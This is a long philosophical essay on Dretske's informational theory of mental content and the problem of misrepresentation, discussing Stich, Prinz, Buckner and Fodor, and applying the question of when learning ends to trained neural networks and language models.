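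Dretske already required control over behaviour in 1981. In his later account, it also helps to fix content, because among the conditions C indicates, C represents only what explains its recruitment. Lockery and Stich compared this account with what neuroscientists knew about simple conditioning and found that it fitted rather well, but they doubted that it would work for human thought. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common complaint that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, when people wanted to know how content helps to cause each particular movement. This complaint matters more for his theory of behaviour than for his theory of content.

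Stich objects that Dretske's account does not settle which content C has. In his version of the box, the experimenter closes a switch, A, which turns on the light and also closes a second switch, B, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed, that pressing the bar will bring some Rat Chow, that pressing it will bring food, and even that the city's power grid is working. Stich would exclude the power grid, but he sees no way to choose among the others, because Dretske relies on our ordinary idea of a function without analysing it. Pressing the bar seems to have been worthwhile because switch B was closed. The light was only a sign of this, and the bar would have worked just as well with the bulb missing. So the question about recruitment may well favour a content other than the obvious one.

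Stich thinks natural cases are no better. In his example, a dog called Fido has a master who fumbles with the door lock when drunk and then beats him. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. His state indicates the sound, a drunken master and a coming beating, and all three help to explain why he learned to hide.

These examples show why learned functions do not resolve Dretske's dilemma. If he allows imperfect indication, he can describe learners who make mistakes, but the function then has to supply the precision that indication lacks. The bird's state came to control snapping because it correlated with specks and because the specks were mostly prey. Both facts belong in the explanation, and the account provides no way to determine which one gives the content. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concluded that Dretske's attempt to derive representation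 from correlation and function fails, though he thought that parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

### Prinz's first causes

Jesse Prinz first published his account in *The duality of content* (2000). Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, describes it as a combination of Dretske's ideas with those of Fodor, whose own theory relies on what would cause a state in other possible situations. On Prinz's account, a concept C refers to Xs if it meets two conditions:

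1. Xs covary with C as a matter of law. Other things being equal, Xs cause tokens of C in every nearby possible world in which the person has the concept, a nearby world being a way things could easily have been.
2. An X was the "incipient cause" of C, the thing that first gave rise to it.

Covariation alone would make C refer to too many things, because anything that looks enough like an X would also cause C. Requiring that an X first caused C excludes the lookalikes. Cows at dusk cause the woman's state R, but if a horse first caused R when she was a child, R refers to horses. The account also differs from Dretske's on the planet where nobody can tell H₂O from XYZ. If someone there learned "water" from XYZ alone, Prinz's conditions make the state refer to XYZ and not to both liquids.

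Prinz's account deals with the first half of Buckner's dilemma because it doesn't require an error-free period of learning. A child can call a donkey a horse on the second day and every week after that, as long as the child encountered a horse first.

This account helps less with the bird. The first speck that the bird snapped at may have been a housefly, but then it was also a fly, prey and a small dark speck, and all of these gave rise to the state together. Prinz tries to separate kinds from appearances with a further test, which he calls a semantic marker. If Xs would still have caused the concept had they looked different, the concept refers to a kind of thing. Otherwise, it refers to things that look a certain way. Artiga replies that this test is too coarse for a concept of monarch butterflies, since monarchs, butterflies and insects are all kinds. He also suspects that Prinz has the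 explanation backwards. If monarchs would still cause my concept after a change of colour, that is presumably because my concept is already about monarchs.

Prinz's conditions could also let R refer to a group that includes cows. The first horse the woman saw was a member of the mixed group of horses and cows at dusk, and members of that group reliably set off R. Prinz can exclude the group by allowing only real kinds as referents, but then he cannot account for concepts that really are broad. Artiga gives the example of John, who injured his sight as a child and cannot tell oranges from tangerines. We would say that John's concept covers both fruits. But if he encountered an orange first, Prinz's conditions make it a concept of oranges alone, and John is wrong whenever he applies it to a tangerine.

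The greatest problem with Prinz's account is how much depends on a single event. If someone sees a caiman once and then applies the same concept to crocodiles for the rest of their life, the account implies that the concept refers to caimans and that the person has been wrong about crocodiles all along. Prinz suggests that the person has acquired a new concept by then, and Artiga asks when this happened. If the new concept began with the first crocodile, we could say the same whenever someone applies a concept to a new sort of thing, and nobody would ever misapply one. If it began later, the person must have misidentified one crocodile and correctly identified the next, with nothing to mark the change. It would be more natural to say that the meaning shifted gradually as the person saw more crocodiles. Dretske's recruitment is itself gradual and could perhaps allow this, but an account that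 relies on one first cause cannot. Prinz took his second condition from Dretske's learning period but kept only the moment when learning starts.

### Content as the direction of correction

As a graduate student, Buckner corresponded with Dretske and insisted that Dretske had been closer to the truth in 1986 than in 1988. He liked the earlier paper's idea that a state can keep representing the same distant object while the stimuli that trigger it change. He concluded that we should ask where learning is taking a state as well as where it has been.

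Many learners predict what they are about to see, hear or feel, and change when the prediction fails. Buckner's example is a plastic decoy duck.

1. The decoy sets off a learner's duck state.
2. From earlier experience, the learner associates this state with feathers, floating and quacking, and so expects all of them.
3. The decoy floats but does not quack. The gap between what the learner expected and what it senses is a prediction error.
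4. The error leads to a revision. For example, quacking may come to count for more in setting off the state, and floating for less.
5. Revisions that lead to fewer errors tend to last, while the others cause more errors and so lead to further revisions.

For a detailed mechanism, Buckner uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a neural network that predicts the next state of its own input and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it can't store every regularity. It has to represent inputs similarly if they predict the same things, and it learns to represent them differently if they predict different things. Similarly, William James reported that claret and Burgundy tasted almost the same to him until he learned through practice which slight differences went with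 which label. Over time, a network like this tends to learn groups of features that reliably occur together in its environment. Buckner thinks these groups mark natural kinds in most cases that concern simple animals.

Buckner therefore defines the content of a state N, which currently indicates some set of features F in an environment E, as the property F+ such that, if N changes at all, properly functioning error correction will very probably change it to indicate F+ better in E. His three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past gives no reason to say that her state indicated cats in particular. But she was very likely to learn the difference, as most children do, so Buckner says that her state already meant "cat" and that she was wrong about the tiger. A reviewer asked why the state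 might not end up tracking tigers. Buckner replied that it might, or it might split in two, and that its content depends on which change was by far the most likely for that child in those surroundings.

The definition can look circular, because it explains content by the correction of errors, and an error seems to be a failure to match the content. Buckner answers that the learner compares the sounds and shapes it expected with those it receives, and never compares its state with the state's true content. The expected sounds and shapes then need contents of their own. He takes these from evolution and simple conditioning, so at the most basic level his account still relies on something like Dretske's recruited indicators. A learner can also make a bad revision, but it will tend to produce more errors and so not last.

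The account meets the first half of the dilemma well. A state may respond to cows, seeds or tigers all through learning and still have a narrow content, provided correction is moving it toward that content. The content may not always be definite, though. Suppose swallowing a seed surprises the bird, which begins to ignore specks that drift. Its state is then on the way to tracking prey, and the seeds were mistakes. But if flies are the only prey of that size for miles around, no prediction will fail in a way that separates "fly" from "prey". James thought we would not tell coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Appealing to natural kinds doesn't settle the matter either, since flies and houseflies are both kinds, as monarchs and butterflies are for Prinz.

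Buckner offers experimental evidence from ravens. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether animals represent what others *see* or only where others' eyes are pointing. Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber trained ravens to look through peepholes and steal food that they saw an experimenter hiding. The ravens later hid food next to a covered window with one peephole open, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as they did when a rival was watching through an open window, although no eyes were in sight. Buckner concludes that their state had been about seeing all along, since it so readily came to respond to a new sign of being seen. The result counts against the idea that the ravens respond only to a fixed set of gaze cues, though some sceptics remain unconvinced. It is weaker evidence about what the state meant *before* the ravens knew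 about peepholes, because someone who thinks the past fixes content could say that the ravens had a narrower content and then learned a broader one.

### A system that never corrects an error

The woman at the hedge goes home and never finds out that she saw a cow. Her state R still means "horse" on Buckner's account, because his definition covers what would happen if error correction changed R. If she had gone to the gate, she would have heard mooing, and R would have become a little better at excluding cows.

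Frogs snap at small pellets as they do at flies, and Buckner supposes that no amount of experience will teach them not to. Fodor remarked that frogs "are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever". If so, on Buckner's account, the frog's state has no forward-looking content. It may have a more modest content, such as "small, dark, moving speck", but that is true of the pellet, so the frog has not made a mistake. Buckner accepts that this differs from Dretske's 1981 account, on which an animal can be mistaken for its whole life. He argues that scientists can test a content only if the animal could at least in principle come to track it.

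Buckner's account faces a more serious problem with people. Cummins imagines experts who understand the difference between mice and shrews and can explain it, but who can only guess which animal is in front of them. No amount of correction would help them. Yet when they take a shrew for a mouse, they surely think something false. Buckner could reply that experts have another kind of content that depends on language and shared theories, a possibility he allows for but does not work out. That seems reasonable, but it means that correcting prediction errors does not determine the content of the experts' thought.

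The account is harder to apply to a system that could once correct itself and no longer can. If a brain injury left the woman with her old concepts but unable to revise them, it would be strange for her thoughts about horses to change their meaning that day. The definition mentions *properly functioning* error correction, so perhaps we should ask what her learning would do if it still worked. But then we need to know what counts as working properly for that part of the brain. A natural answer is whatever evolution selected it to do, which would make the account depend on history again.

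The horse network is in this position by design, because the engineers stopped changing its weights after training. It also learned from labels, and Buckner avoids basing his account on such networks because whoever supplies the labels has already done the classifying that the account is supposed to explain. Setting that aside, the state behind the output "horse" either has no forward-looking content now, or has whatever content further training would move it towards. In the second case, its content depends on which photographs the engineers would use. If they added correctly labelled photographs of cows at dusk, the state would move towards representing horses, but if they reused the old photographs, it might not change. Dretske's learned functions do not raise this problem, because a state that acquired its function in training keeps it after training stops.

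## Whether there is a point at which learning ends

Dretske's 1981 account works only if learning ends at some point. While a child is still learning "bird", the things that trigger her mental state help fix what it means. Once she has learned it, she makes a mistake if anything other than a bird triggers that state. Fodor denied that there is any moment when lessons stop shaping how a person uses a symbol and the person begins to use it "in earnest". He described a trainee whose training period ends when "a whistle blows (or whatever)", but he did not think real learners are like this.

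Suppose a girl of two and a half says "horse" to a pony, a picture in a book and a donkey. Her father says yes to the pony and the picture, and tells her that the donkey is a donkey. Each time, she is both saying what she sees and finding out whether she has the word right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes children's trial and confident uses of a word as thoroughly mixed together, and suggests that learning may be lifelong. Dretske allowed that a concept may go on improving after the child has acquired it. He therefore needs an earlier point, when the child can already pick out birds, but that point is no easier to date.

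Scientists often get exact laws out of untidy facts by idealizing. The law of the pendulum, T = 2π√(l/g), gives the time of a swing from the pendulum's length l and the strength of gravity g, and ignores friction and air resistance. Cummins, in a chapter that follows *Covariance II*, explains that this works because friction does not change l or g, so we can add its effects afterwards. We can't likewise imagine a learning period that ends cleanly and add the untidy details later, because where the period ends is not independent of those details. If the donkey appears during the learning period, it helps to fix what the girl's state means, and if it appears afterwards, it is something she got wrong. Fodor doubted that any idealization would make the period "sufficiently rigorous to underwrite the distinction between truth and falsity".

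He called all this "limbering up" for his main objection, which concerns inputs that never occurred during learning. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls the point about timing relatively technical, which seems fair if we take the point on its own. But it becomes much more serious once we add that learners make mistakes.

### States that nobody learned

Some states may have no learning period. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes imaginary rabbits with a mutation that produces neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs notice these rabbits less often, so the neurons spread through the population. Suppose that a young rabbit, on its first trip out of the burrow, freezes at a log shaped like a dog. It seems to have made a mistake. But the rabbit has had no learning period, so on an account based only on learning, nothing in its past makes freezing at the log a mistake.

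Fodor thought this was bad for both him and Dretske. Fodor believed in innate information and wanted to allow that some of it could be false. Slater notes that Dretske had hoped to show that mental states differ from physical ones only in degree, but this separates minds sharply from smoke and tree rings. The second objection seems weaker. Dretske always held that thoughts can be false and smoke cannot, so he needed some difference between them, and learning is a reasonable choice.

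The first complaint is harder to answer, particularly for anyone who thinks, as many cognitive scientists do, that much of the mind is innate. Dretske replied that natural selection can give a state its content when learning has not. But the neurons would have helped rabbits just as much if their job was to detect things that *look* like dogs. Some philosophers answer that only real dogs eat rabbits, so the explanation of the neurons' success must mention dogs. Others reply that, in that case, it should mention predators of a certain kind. The disjunction problem thus arises for natural selection as well as for learning.

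Fodor also doubted that evolution works on single representations. He thought brains are too plastic and differ too much from one another, and that if evolution did work that way, we might expect people to be born with ideas of skyscrapers and movie stars. If he was right, fewer states need an evolutionary history, which helps Dretske a little. But the states that do need one still have the problem of timing, because dogs are still catching rabbits and nothing marks the generation in which the neurons finished acquiring their function.

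### Learning with mistakes in it

The 1981 account also requires an error-free learning period, because a state can come to mean "horse" only if the probability of a horse, given that state, was 1 during that period. Suppose the girl's father records what is in front of her each time her "horse" state occurs. The figures are invented.

| Week | Times the state occurred | Horses | Donkeys and cows |
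|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Over all seven weeks, the share of horses is 56 out of 70, or 0.8. From week 5 to week 7 it is 28 out of 30, or about 0.93. Only in week 6 is it 1. (Dretske's probabilities reflect lawful connections and not mere counts, so even a perfect week might just have been lucky. That makes a suitable period harder to find.)

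We have to know what her state means before we can find the learning period that is supposed to give it that meaning. Suppose Dretske says that her learning finished in week 6, and that the donkey in week 7 was her first real mistake. He would be choosing week 6 because it contains no errors, which assumes that her responses to donkeys and cows were errors. If her state means "horse, donkey or cow", then no week contained an error, and there is no reason to choose week 6 over any other.

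Cummins thought the only way out of this circle was to stipulate that an episode counts as learning only if it produces a perfect indicator. He considered the stipulation risky, because creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Perhaps no creature has ever learned anything in this strict sense. If so, Dretske's theory would imply that nobody has acquired a concept from examples.

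Slater raised a related objection to Dretske's 1986 account, on which learning attaches a new stimulus to a state only if the stimulus really is a sign of what the state already indicates. By definition, then, Dretske's learner cannot learn anything false. Slater called it the Perfect Learner and pointed out that real animals are nothing like it. They learn to avoid harmless foods because the taste was unfamiliar. After feeling pain, they attack the next provocative-looking object and ignore the things that could have caused the pain. They also go on avoiding a stimulus long after it has stopped predicting anything bad. Dretske could reply that an animal always learns correctly what went with what *in its experience*. But if "experience" means how the animal represents the world, the reply assumes representation.

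Perfect indication isn't enough for learning either. Slater describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla trained two groups of rats. In both groups a shock accompanied every tone, so the probability of a shock, given the tone, was 1. One group also received shocks without any tone. When Rescorla later played the tone while the rats were pressing a bar, it did not put this group off, although they had received more shocks overall. Rats apparently learn whether the tone makes a shock more likely than it would otherwise be. The 1981 definition requires the probability to be below 1 without the signal, but does not specify how far below. So it defines something rather different from what drives learning, at least in this case.

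Godfrey-Smith (1989) wrote in *Misinformation* that error had been the most persistent problem for informational theories. Dretske sometimes required only that training be "reasonably successful". This weaker requirement would avoid the first half of Buckner's dilemma, but Dretske had insisted on a probability of 1 because he thought any lower threshold was arbitrary. If 0.93 is high enough for the girl's lessons, he must explain why 0.8 is not.

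### Whether a vague boundary is good enough

If Fodor's objection is only that learning has no sharp end, the obvious reply is that a distinction can be real without a sharp line. No particular day separates childhood from adulthood, yet a toddler is a child and her grandmother is not. The woman at the hedge learned to recognise horses some thirty years ago, so she is surely past the learning stage, whenever it ended. Truth is not always sharp either. "He is bald" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false of a man whose hair is thinning, but that doesn't mean there are no bald men.

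This leaves borderline uses, such as the donkey in week 7. One way to treat them is to consider every reasonable date for the end of learning. A use is false if it counts as false whichever date we choose, and it has no definite truth value if it counts as false on some dates and true on others. The girl's thought about the donkey would then have no definite truth value, which is odd, since her father has no doubt that she got it wrong. Dretske could answer that the *word* "horse" has a settled meaning in English, so she misused the word even if her own state had no definite content yet. This is a good answer for a child who is learning to talk, but it does not help with a rat, which has no public language to misuse.

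It also matters which dates are reasonable for the end of learning, because on the 1981 account a later date includes more mistakes in the learning period and so tends to make the content broader. If learning is lifelong, a date after the evening at the hedge is as reasonable as any, and that date makes the cow part of what the woman learned from. Her thought then becomes a borderline case too, which the account was supposed to prevent.

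Perhaps we can rule out such late dates because nobody corrected her that evening and nothing in her changed, so she was not learning. But suppose she had walked to the gate, found a cow and become a little better at telling the two apart. Then the same token would have been part of a lesson and would have counted towards what her state means. On this version of the account, an undiscovered mistake is a real mistake, but it might not have been one if she had discovered it and learned from it. To avoid this, Dretske would have to discount the uses that get corrected without mentioning what those uses were supposed to mean.

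Another suggestion is that content settles by degrees, so that in week 7 the girl's state is, say, nine-tenths of the way to meaning "horse", and her thought about the donkey is mostly false. This isn't absurd, since some philosophers accept degrees of truth for words like "bald". But the number needs a source, and the obvious one is the proportion of horses among the things that set off the state. A probability below 1 is then fixing content after all. Degrees also make it harder to explain what she does. If she holds out a carrot to the donkey, we would like to explain this by saying that she thinks it is a horse, but it is unclear how that explanation works if her state only partly means "horse".

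We could also let people's interests settle the borderline cases, but then the account would break the naturalistic condition. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to push doorbells and releases more and more of them into the neighbourhood. She suggests that the point at which a ringing bell stops being a sign of a person on the porch depends on how much you want a visitor. Someone who is desperate for a new mascara, and believes that only door-to-door sellers have it, might put up with many pigeons. To keep the naturalistic condition, anyone who defends a vague boundary has to leave the borderline cases unsettled, as we seem forced to do with Stich's bird in the middle of the butterfly region.

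Recruitment, the process by which learning puts a state in control of behaviour, may be easier to date than learning in general. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, looked at records of individual pigeons, rats, rabbits and mice in standard conditioning experiments. Most of the animals jumped abruptly from hardly responding to responding regularly. The smooth curves in textbooks come from averaging many animals that jumped at different times. If a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on, we might therefore date the recruitment to within a few trials. A response during the jump would have no definite truth value, but that seems a minor problem.

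The difficulty is greater for people. The woman's state R may have gained control of the word "horse" at two, of holding out a carrot at five, and of keeping clear of hind legs after an accident at ten. It is not obvious which of these dates matters for content. Another question, which Slater asks, is how long a correlation has to last before it can give a state its meaning. If what R responds to changes slowly, we could say that R has had several meanings in turn, and then a mistake at ten might be the beginning of a new meaning. Even if we know when a state was recruited to control some behaviour, we still have to decide how much of the history before or after that date should count.

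### When a model's training ends

The horse network stops learning when the engineers stop changing its weights and save them in a file, and they can say on what day they did it. After that, no photograph from a user affects how the network responds to the next one. Because the network's learning has a definite end, as no child's does, the plainest version of Fodor's objection does not apply to it.

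The date on which training ends is precise, but it may not be important. Suppose the engineers save a copy of the network on Monday and keep training the original until Tuesday, and the extra day happens not to affect how it responds to horses and cows. On Monday evening, they give both networks the same photograph of a cow, and both output "horse". If learning ends when the weights stop changing for good, then the copy has made a mistake and the original is still learning, even though both did the same calculation.

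The sensible response is that what a state means at a given time depends on the training up to that time, whether or not more training follows. But then the end of training is not what makes error possible, and we also have to ask about responses *during* training. Each of those responses helps to change the weights, so it is both a use of the network's current state and part of a lesson, as in the case of the girl and the donkey.

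Large language models have more points at which learning might be said to end, because developers usually train them in stages. The first stage, pretraining, trains the model to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, and reinforcement learning trains it using rewards for its own answers. Some developers publish the weights after pretraining, and other people then either use the model as it is or train it further, so learning can end at that point for one copy and continue for another.

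If only the last stage of training counted as the learning period, a state that formed in pretraining and survived unchanged would be rather like an innate one, because the model would already have it when the learning period began. That suggests counting all the stages. But then the learning period includes several different training signals, and each may have its own effect on what the model's states are about.

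A user can also teach a model something without changing any weights. Suppose someone types descriptions of six horses, marks each one "blick" or "not blick", and asks about a seventh. The horses marked "blick" all have white faces. A good model will usually answer correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works because the model takes the earlier conversation as input at every later step, which changes its activations. If the model later applies "blick" to a brown-faced horse with white feet, it seems to have misapplied a word that it picked up a few lines before. Yet if learning ended with the last change to the weights, the model picked up the word after it had finished learning. If in-context learning counts as learning, learning continues for as long as anyone is using the model, and Fodor's objection applies to models much as it does to people.

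In 2026 developers still generally release large language models as numbered versions, and a version's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Some products keep notes on earlier conversations and add them to the model's input later, which makes in-context learning last longer. A few systems change their weights while people are using them. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It recorded which suggestions users accepted or rejected, trained the model on those choices, and released new versions throughout the day, so any suggestion shown to a user could also become training data.

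We could say that each version of the weights has the contents that training up to that point has given it. This is more exact than anything we can say about a child, because the developer can save every version. It also means that a state's meaning might change several times a day. If the Cursor model makes an odd suggestion in the morning, users accept it, and the model makes it regularly by the evening, the same suggestion could be an error in one version and correct in the next.

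### Wrong labels in the training data

Even if we know exactly when training ended, the training itself may have contained errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used trained networks to find doubtful labels in ten widely used datasets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories that researchers have long used to train and compare image networks, at least 6 per cent were wrong. Researchers use the validation photographs only for testing, but ImageNet's makers collected the training photographs in much the same way, so the training labels are probably wrong at a broadly similar rate.

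Dretske's bag of red and white balls happened to have the same proportions, and he thought them too low for knowledge. By that standard, an ImageNet label does not carry the information that the photograph shows what the label names.

Suppose that 6 of every 100 photographs labeled "horse" in our engineers' collection show cows, and that the network learns to output "horse" for all 100. Those six labels are mistakes, because "horse" is an English word and somebody misapplied it. But on the 1981 account, the pattern of activations inside the network gets its content from what it carried information about as it developed, not from English. The probability of a horse, given the pattern, was only 0.94, so the pattern cannot mean "horse". The most specific content it could have is something like "horse or cow of that sort", and the six cow photographs were good examples of that content. If a user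 later supplies a photograph of a similar cow and the network outputs "horse", it has made no mistake.

Dretske cannot ignore the wrong labels as he ignored the possibility that a voltmeter's spring would weaken. That possibility is remote, but six labels in a hundred are wrong. We also cannot leave these labels out *because* they are wrong, since we would again be using the content to choose the lessons.

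Networks do not always learn the wrong labels they train on. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's method depends on this, because it looks for cases where a network's prediction conflicts with the label. If the mislabelled cows have nothing special in common, a network may output "cow" for many of them despite the labels, and its "horse" pattern may then correlate with horses more closely than the labels did. This doesn't solve the problem for the 1981 account, because such a network will usually still misclassify some of its training photographs, and a single cow that sets off the pattern brings the probability below 1.

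The recruitment account works better for scattered errors of this kind. The 94 horses explain why the pattern gained control of the output "horse", and a few assorted cows add almost nothing to that explanation. The account works less well when the errors are systematic. If one labeller mistook every black cow in poor light for a horse, then black cows in poor light are part of the reason the pattern controls that output.

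## Fodor's objection from inputs that never occurred during learning

Fodor argued that Dretske's 1981 account would fail even if learning did end at a definite moment and contained no mistakes. He called the attempt to separate learning from later use "ingenious but hopeless". He thought the real problem was that many of the things that set off a state after training would also have set it off during training if the learner had met them. Given what Dretske means by a lawful connection, those things seem to belong to the state's content too.

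### The objection step by step

Let R be the state, S the kind of thing the trainee learns from, and T some other kind of thing. For a girl learning to recognise dogs, S could be dogs and T could be foxes.

1. During training, every S sets off R and nothing else does.
2. Training ends.
3. Later the trainee meets a T for the first time, and it sets off R. Dretske wants to say that R means "S" and that this token is false.
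4. But if the trainee had met a T during training, it would have set off R then as well.
5. R means whatever training correlated it with, and a lawful correlation covers the things that *would* have set off R as well as the things that did.
6. So training correlated R with "S or T".
7. R therefore means "S or T". The thing in front of the trainee is a T, so the token is true.

The fourth step depends on when the T appears. On the first day of training, R may not exist yet, so a fox could not cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this difficulty with the example of a student who sees a fox immediately after finishing training and takes it for a dog. If the student had seen the fox just before training ended, they would surely have made the same mistake. Cummins, in the chapter after *Covariance II*, finds it hard to see how R could have been a perfect sign of dogs during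 training if the same state can occur without a dog afterwards.

Fodor's argument doesn't cover every mistake. If the woman at the hedge loses most of her sight at seventy, a cow in full daylight may set off her "horse" state, although it would not have done so when she was four. Fodor stipulates that T would have set off the state during training, so Dretske can still count her response as a mistake. But most everyday errors would also have happened during training if the same input had occurred. A cow at dusk, for example, would have fooled her at four at least as easily as it does now.

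No one can appeal to failing eyes in the case of the horse network, because the engineers fixed its weights at the end of training. It responds to a user's photograph exactly as it would have just before training stopped. The fourth step, which is a plausible guess about a child's past, is therefore true of every input to a network with fixed weights.

### Why the missing cases count

Dretske could reply that only what happened during training should count. The girl never met a fox in her lessons, and every token of R came from a dog.

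Dretske cannot say this under his own theory of information, because what a reading is about depends, on that theory, on what would have happened if things had been different. He gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F in his room while someone else's room is also at 72°F. The reading carries information only about his room, because the thermometer would not have read 72°F unless his room had been at that temperature, but it could still have read 72°F if the other room had been at a different temperature.

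Dretske also needs the missing cases to keep contents from being too narrow. Suppose that every horse the woman saw as a child was in daylight and within five miles of her village. Going by the record alone, the probability of "horse in daylight within five miles of the village", given R, was 1. Dretske takes a state's content from the most specific information it carries about its object, and this is more specific than "horse". So R would mean "horse in daylight within five miles of the village", and it would have misrepresented the first horse she saw farther away. Dretske can avoid this result because he holds that a mere accident of location carries no information. In his own example, all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, and a state can still carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. But the village drops out of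 R's content because a horse elsewhere would also have set off R, and the lessons included no such horse.

Fodor found direct evidence that Dretske accepted this way of counting. On the planet where somebody learns "water" from XYZ alone, Dretske gave that person's state the content "H₂O or XYZ", although H₂O could be part of that content only because of inputs that never occurred during learning. Fodor described this as a "principle of charity" in causal theories, under which we give a state the content it correlates with best.

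If S is XYZ and T is H₂O, the planet case fits the seven steps exactly. Dretske accepts the conclusion for the liquids, so he needs a reason to reject it for the fox and the cow.

There is a fairly good reason to count the cow as a mistake. Dretske calculates probabilities relative to channel conditions, the background we hold fixed when we ask what a signal shows. If we treat the daylight of the woman's lessons as part of that background, we ask what would have set off R *in daylight*. Cows would not have, so R means "horse", and the cow at dusk is a mistake. H₂O would have set off the other person's state in any light, so that state covers both liquids. This approach also correctly gives a broad content to the state of someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in good light.

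This reply requires a way to decide what belongs to the background. The woman presumably has another state that indicates when it is getting dark. That state is about the light, so it would be absurd to hold the light fixed for it. We hold the light fixed for R because we already take R to be about animals, but the theory was supposed to explain what R is about. Dretske defines what a signal shows about a given object, so he may be entitled to take some object as given, but he needs a way to identify it that doesn't rely on the content of R. The reply also doesn't help with the girl who sees her first fox from three feet away at noon, because this version of the account implies that she is right to call it a dog.

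### What a test with rust can show

Dretske excluded "contains oxygen" from a child's concept of water by pointing out that she would not call rust "water". This test causes him more trouble, because it uses her response to a sample she had never encountered to show what she learned.

We can give the girl with the dogs the same kind of test by showing her a fox, which she calls "dog". If a new sample can reveal that a child did not learn "contains oxygen", it seems that a new sample could also reveal that this girl learned "dog or fox". Dretske needs some difference between the cases to justify treating the response to rust as evidence about the content and the response to the fox as an error.

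He might say that the test works in one direction only. If a child doesn't respond to something, it is not part of what her state means, but her responding to something doesn't show that it is. This would fit the way he uses the rust, but the reply fails because children also make mistakes by failing to respond. A child who has seen water only in glasses and baths may look at a brown puddle and deny that it is water. By the one-way test, her state means something like "clear water", and she is right about the puddle. Yet we would normally say that she has failed to recognise water, just as the girl failed to recognise that the fox was not a dog.

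The test may instead be meant only to find the property that causes her response. Dretske says that the causally effective properties settle what the child has learned. But the property that causes the girl to say "dog" when she sees the fox is presumably some mixture of pointed ears, fur and a tail, all of which foxes have. The content would then be something like "animal that looks like this", which is no better for Dretske than "dog or fox". To conclude from the test that she means "dog", we would have to know beforehand which of her answers to trust.

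### Quus and finite lessons

Kripke's example of quus shows why Dretske can't avoid the difficulty by relying on more lessons. If a teacher who has set only sums of numbers below 57 then sets 68 + 57 and marks 125 as correct, that rules out Kripke's version of quus but not one that departs from addition at 1,000. However long the lessons go on, they contain a finite number of sums, and some function will match addition on all of them but differ from addition on the next.

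The same problem arises in lessons about animals. Negative examples, which Dretske includes in his lessons about birds, help. If the teacher marks foxes as wrong, the girl may learn to exclude them. But nobody can show her everything that is not a dog, and if a lookalike is missing from the lessons, they fit the rival content "dog or that lookalike" as well as they fit "dog".

The dispositional reply to Kripke is that the pupil *would* have answered 125. This rules out quus. It also rules out strange rival meanings for the horse state, such as "horse before 2040 and cow afterwards", since nothing in the woman is set to change on that date. It leaves the rivals that match the learner's own mistakes, such as "horse or cow at dusk". Artiga raises the same point against a possible defence of Prinz that separates concepts by what a person is disposed to apply them to.

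The lessons that took place are compatible with too many contents, and adding all the responses the learner would have given to other inputs selects the wrong one. Dretske therefore has to include some of the cases that never occurred and exclude others, but he cannot exclude them on the ground that the learner would have got them wrong.

### What the teacher would have corrected

Fodor considered a reply on Dretske's behalf. If the girl had met a fox during training, it would have set off R and she would have said "dog", but her teacher would have corrected her. A dog would also have set off R, but nobody would have corrected her for calling it a dog. Perhaps R means "dog" because dogs are the things she could have called "dog" without being corrected.

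Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could appeal to the teacher's intention to reward only responses to dogs. That appeal would give up Dretske's main principle, that a state's correlation with the world fixes its content. It would also violate the naturalistic condition, which mattered to Fodor as much as to Dretske.

The complaint about the main principle is not decisive, because Dretske could change the principle. Feedback was already part of his account of the child and the bird, so letting it help fix the content would be a small change. The complaint about intentions is more serious, but there may be a way around it. A teacher's headshake is a bodily movement, so we could say that R means whatever would not have led her to shake her head, without mentioning her intentions.

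But teachers make mistakes. If the woman at the hedge had seen the cow at dusk with her father when she was four and called it a horse, he might well have made the same mistake and told her she was right. If his behaviour determined what R means, R would mean "horse, or cow that would have fooled her father". We want to discount his approval because he would have been wrong, but this assumes that *his* word "horse" means "horse" and not "horse or cow at dusk". The disjunction problem therefore arises again for the father's word. A second teacher would catch some of his mistakes, but a whole village can share a mistake, such as taking a shrew for a mouse.

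### Correction that nobody intends

Some corrections come from the environment rather than from a person. When a reflection sets off the rat's light detector while the light is off, the rat presses the lever and no food arrives. If reflections had been common during training, many presses would have gone unrewarded, and the rat would probably have learned to ignore reflections. An experimenter built the box, but an animal could have learned the same thing from a bush that bore fruit only in sunlight. The account doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so natural rewards do seem to answer Fodor's complaint about naturalism.

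The weakness of natural correction is that it changes only the responses that make a difference to the animal. A bird that has learned to avoid monarchs also avoids viceroys, and because it never eats one, it never finds out that viceroys taste different. The young rabbit that freezes at a log loses a few seconds and learns nothing. If R means whatever natural correction would have left alone, the viceroy and the log are part of what these animals' states mean. When correction does occur, it preserves whatever responses are useful. A bird that needs food will stop snapping at seeds, but nothing will correct it for snapping at a nourishing beetle, so its state comes to mean "prey" rather than "fly".

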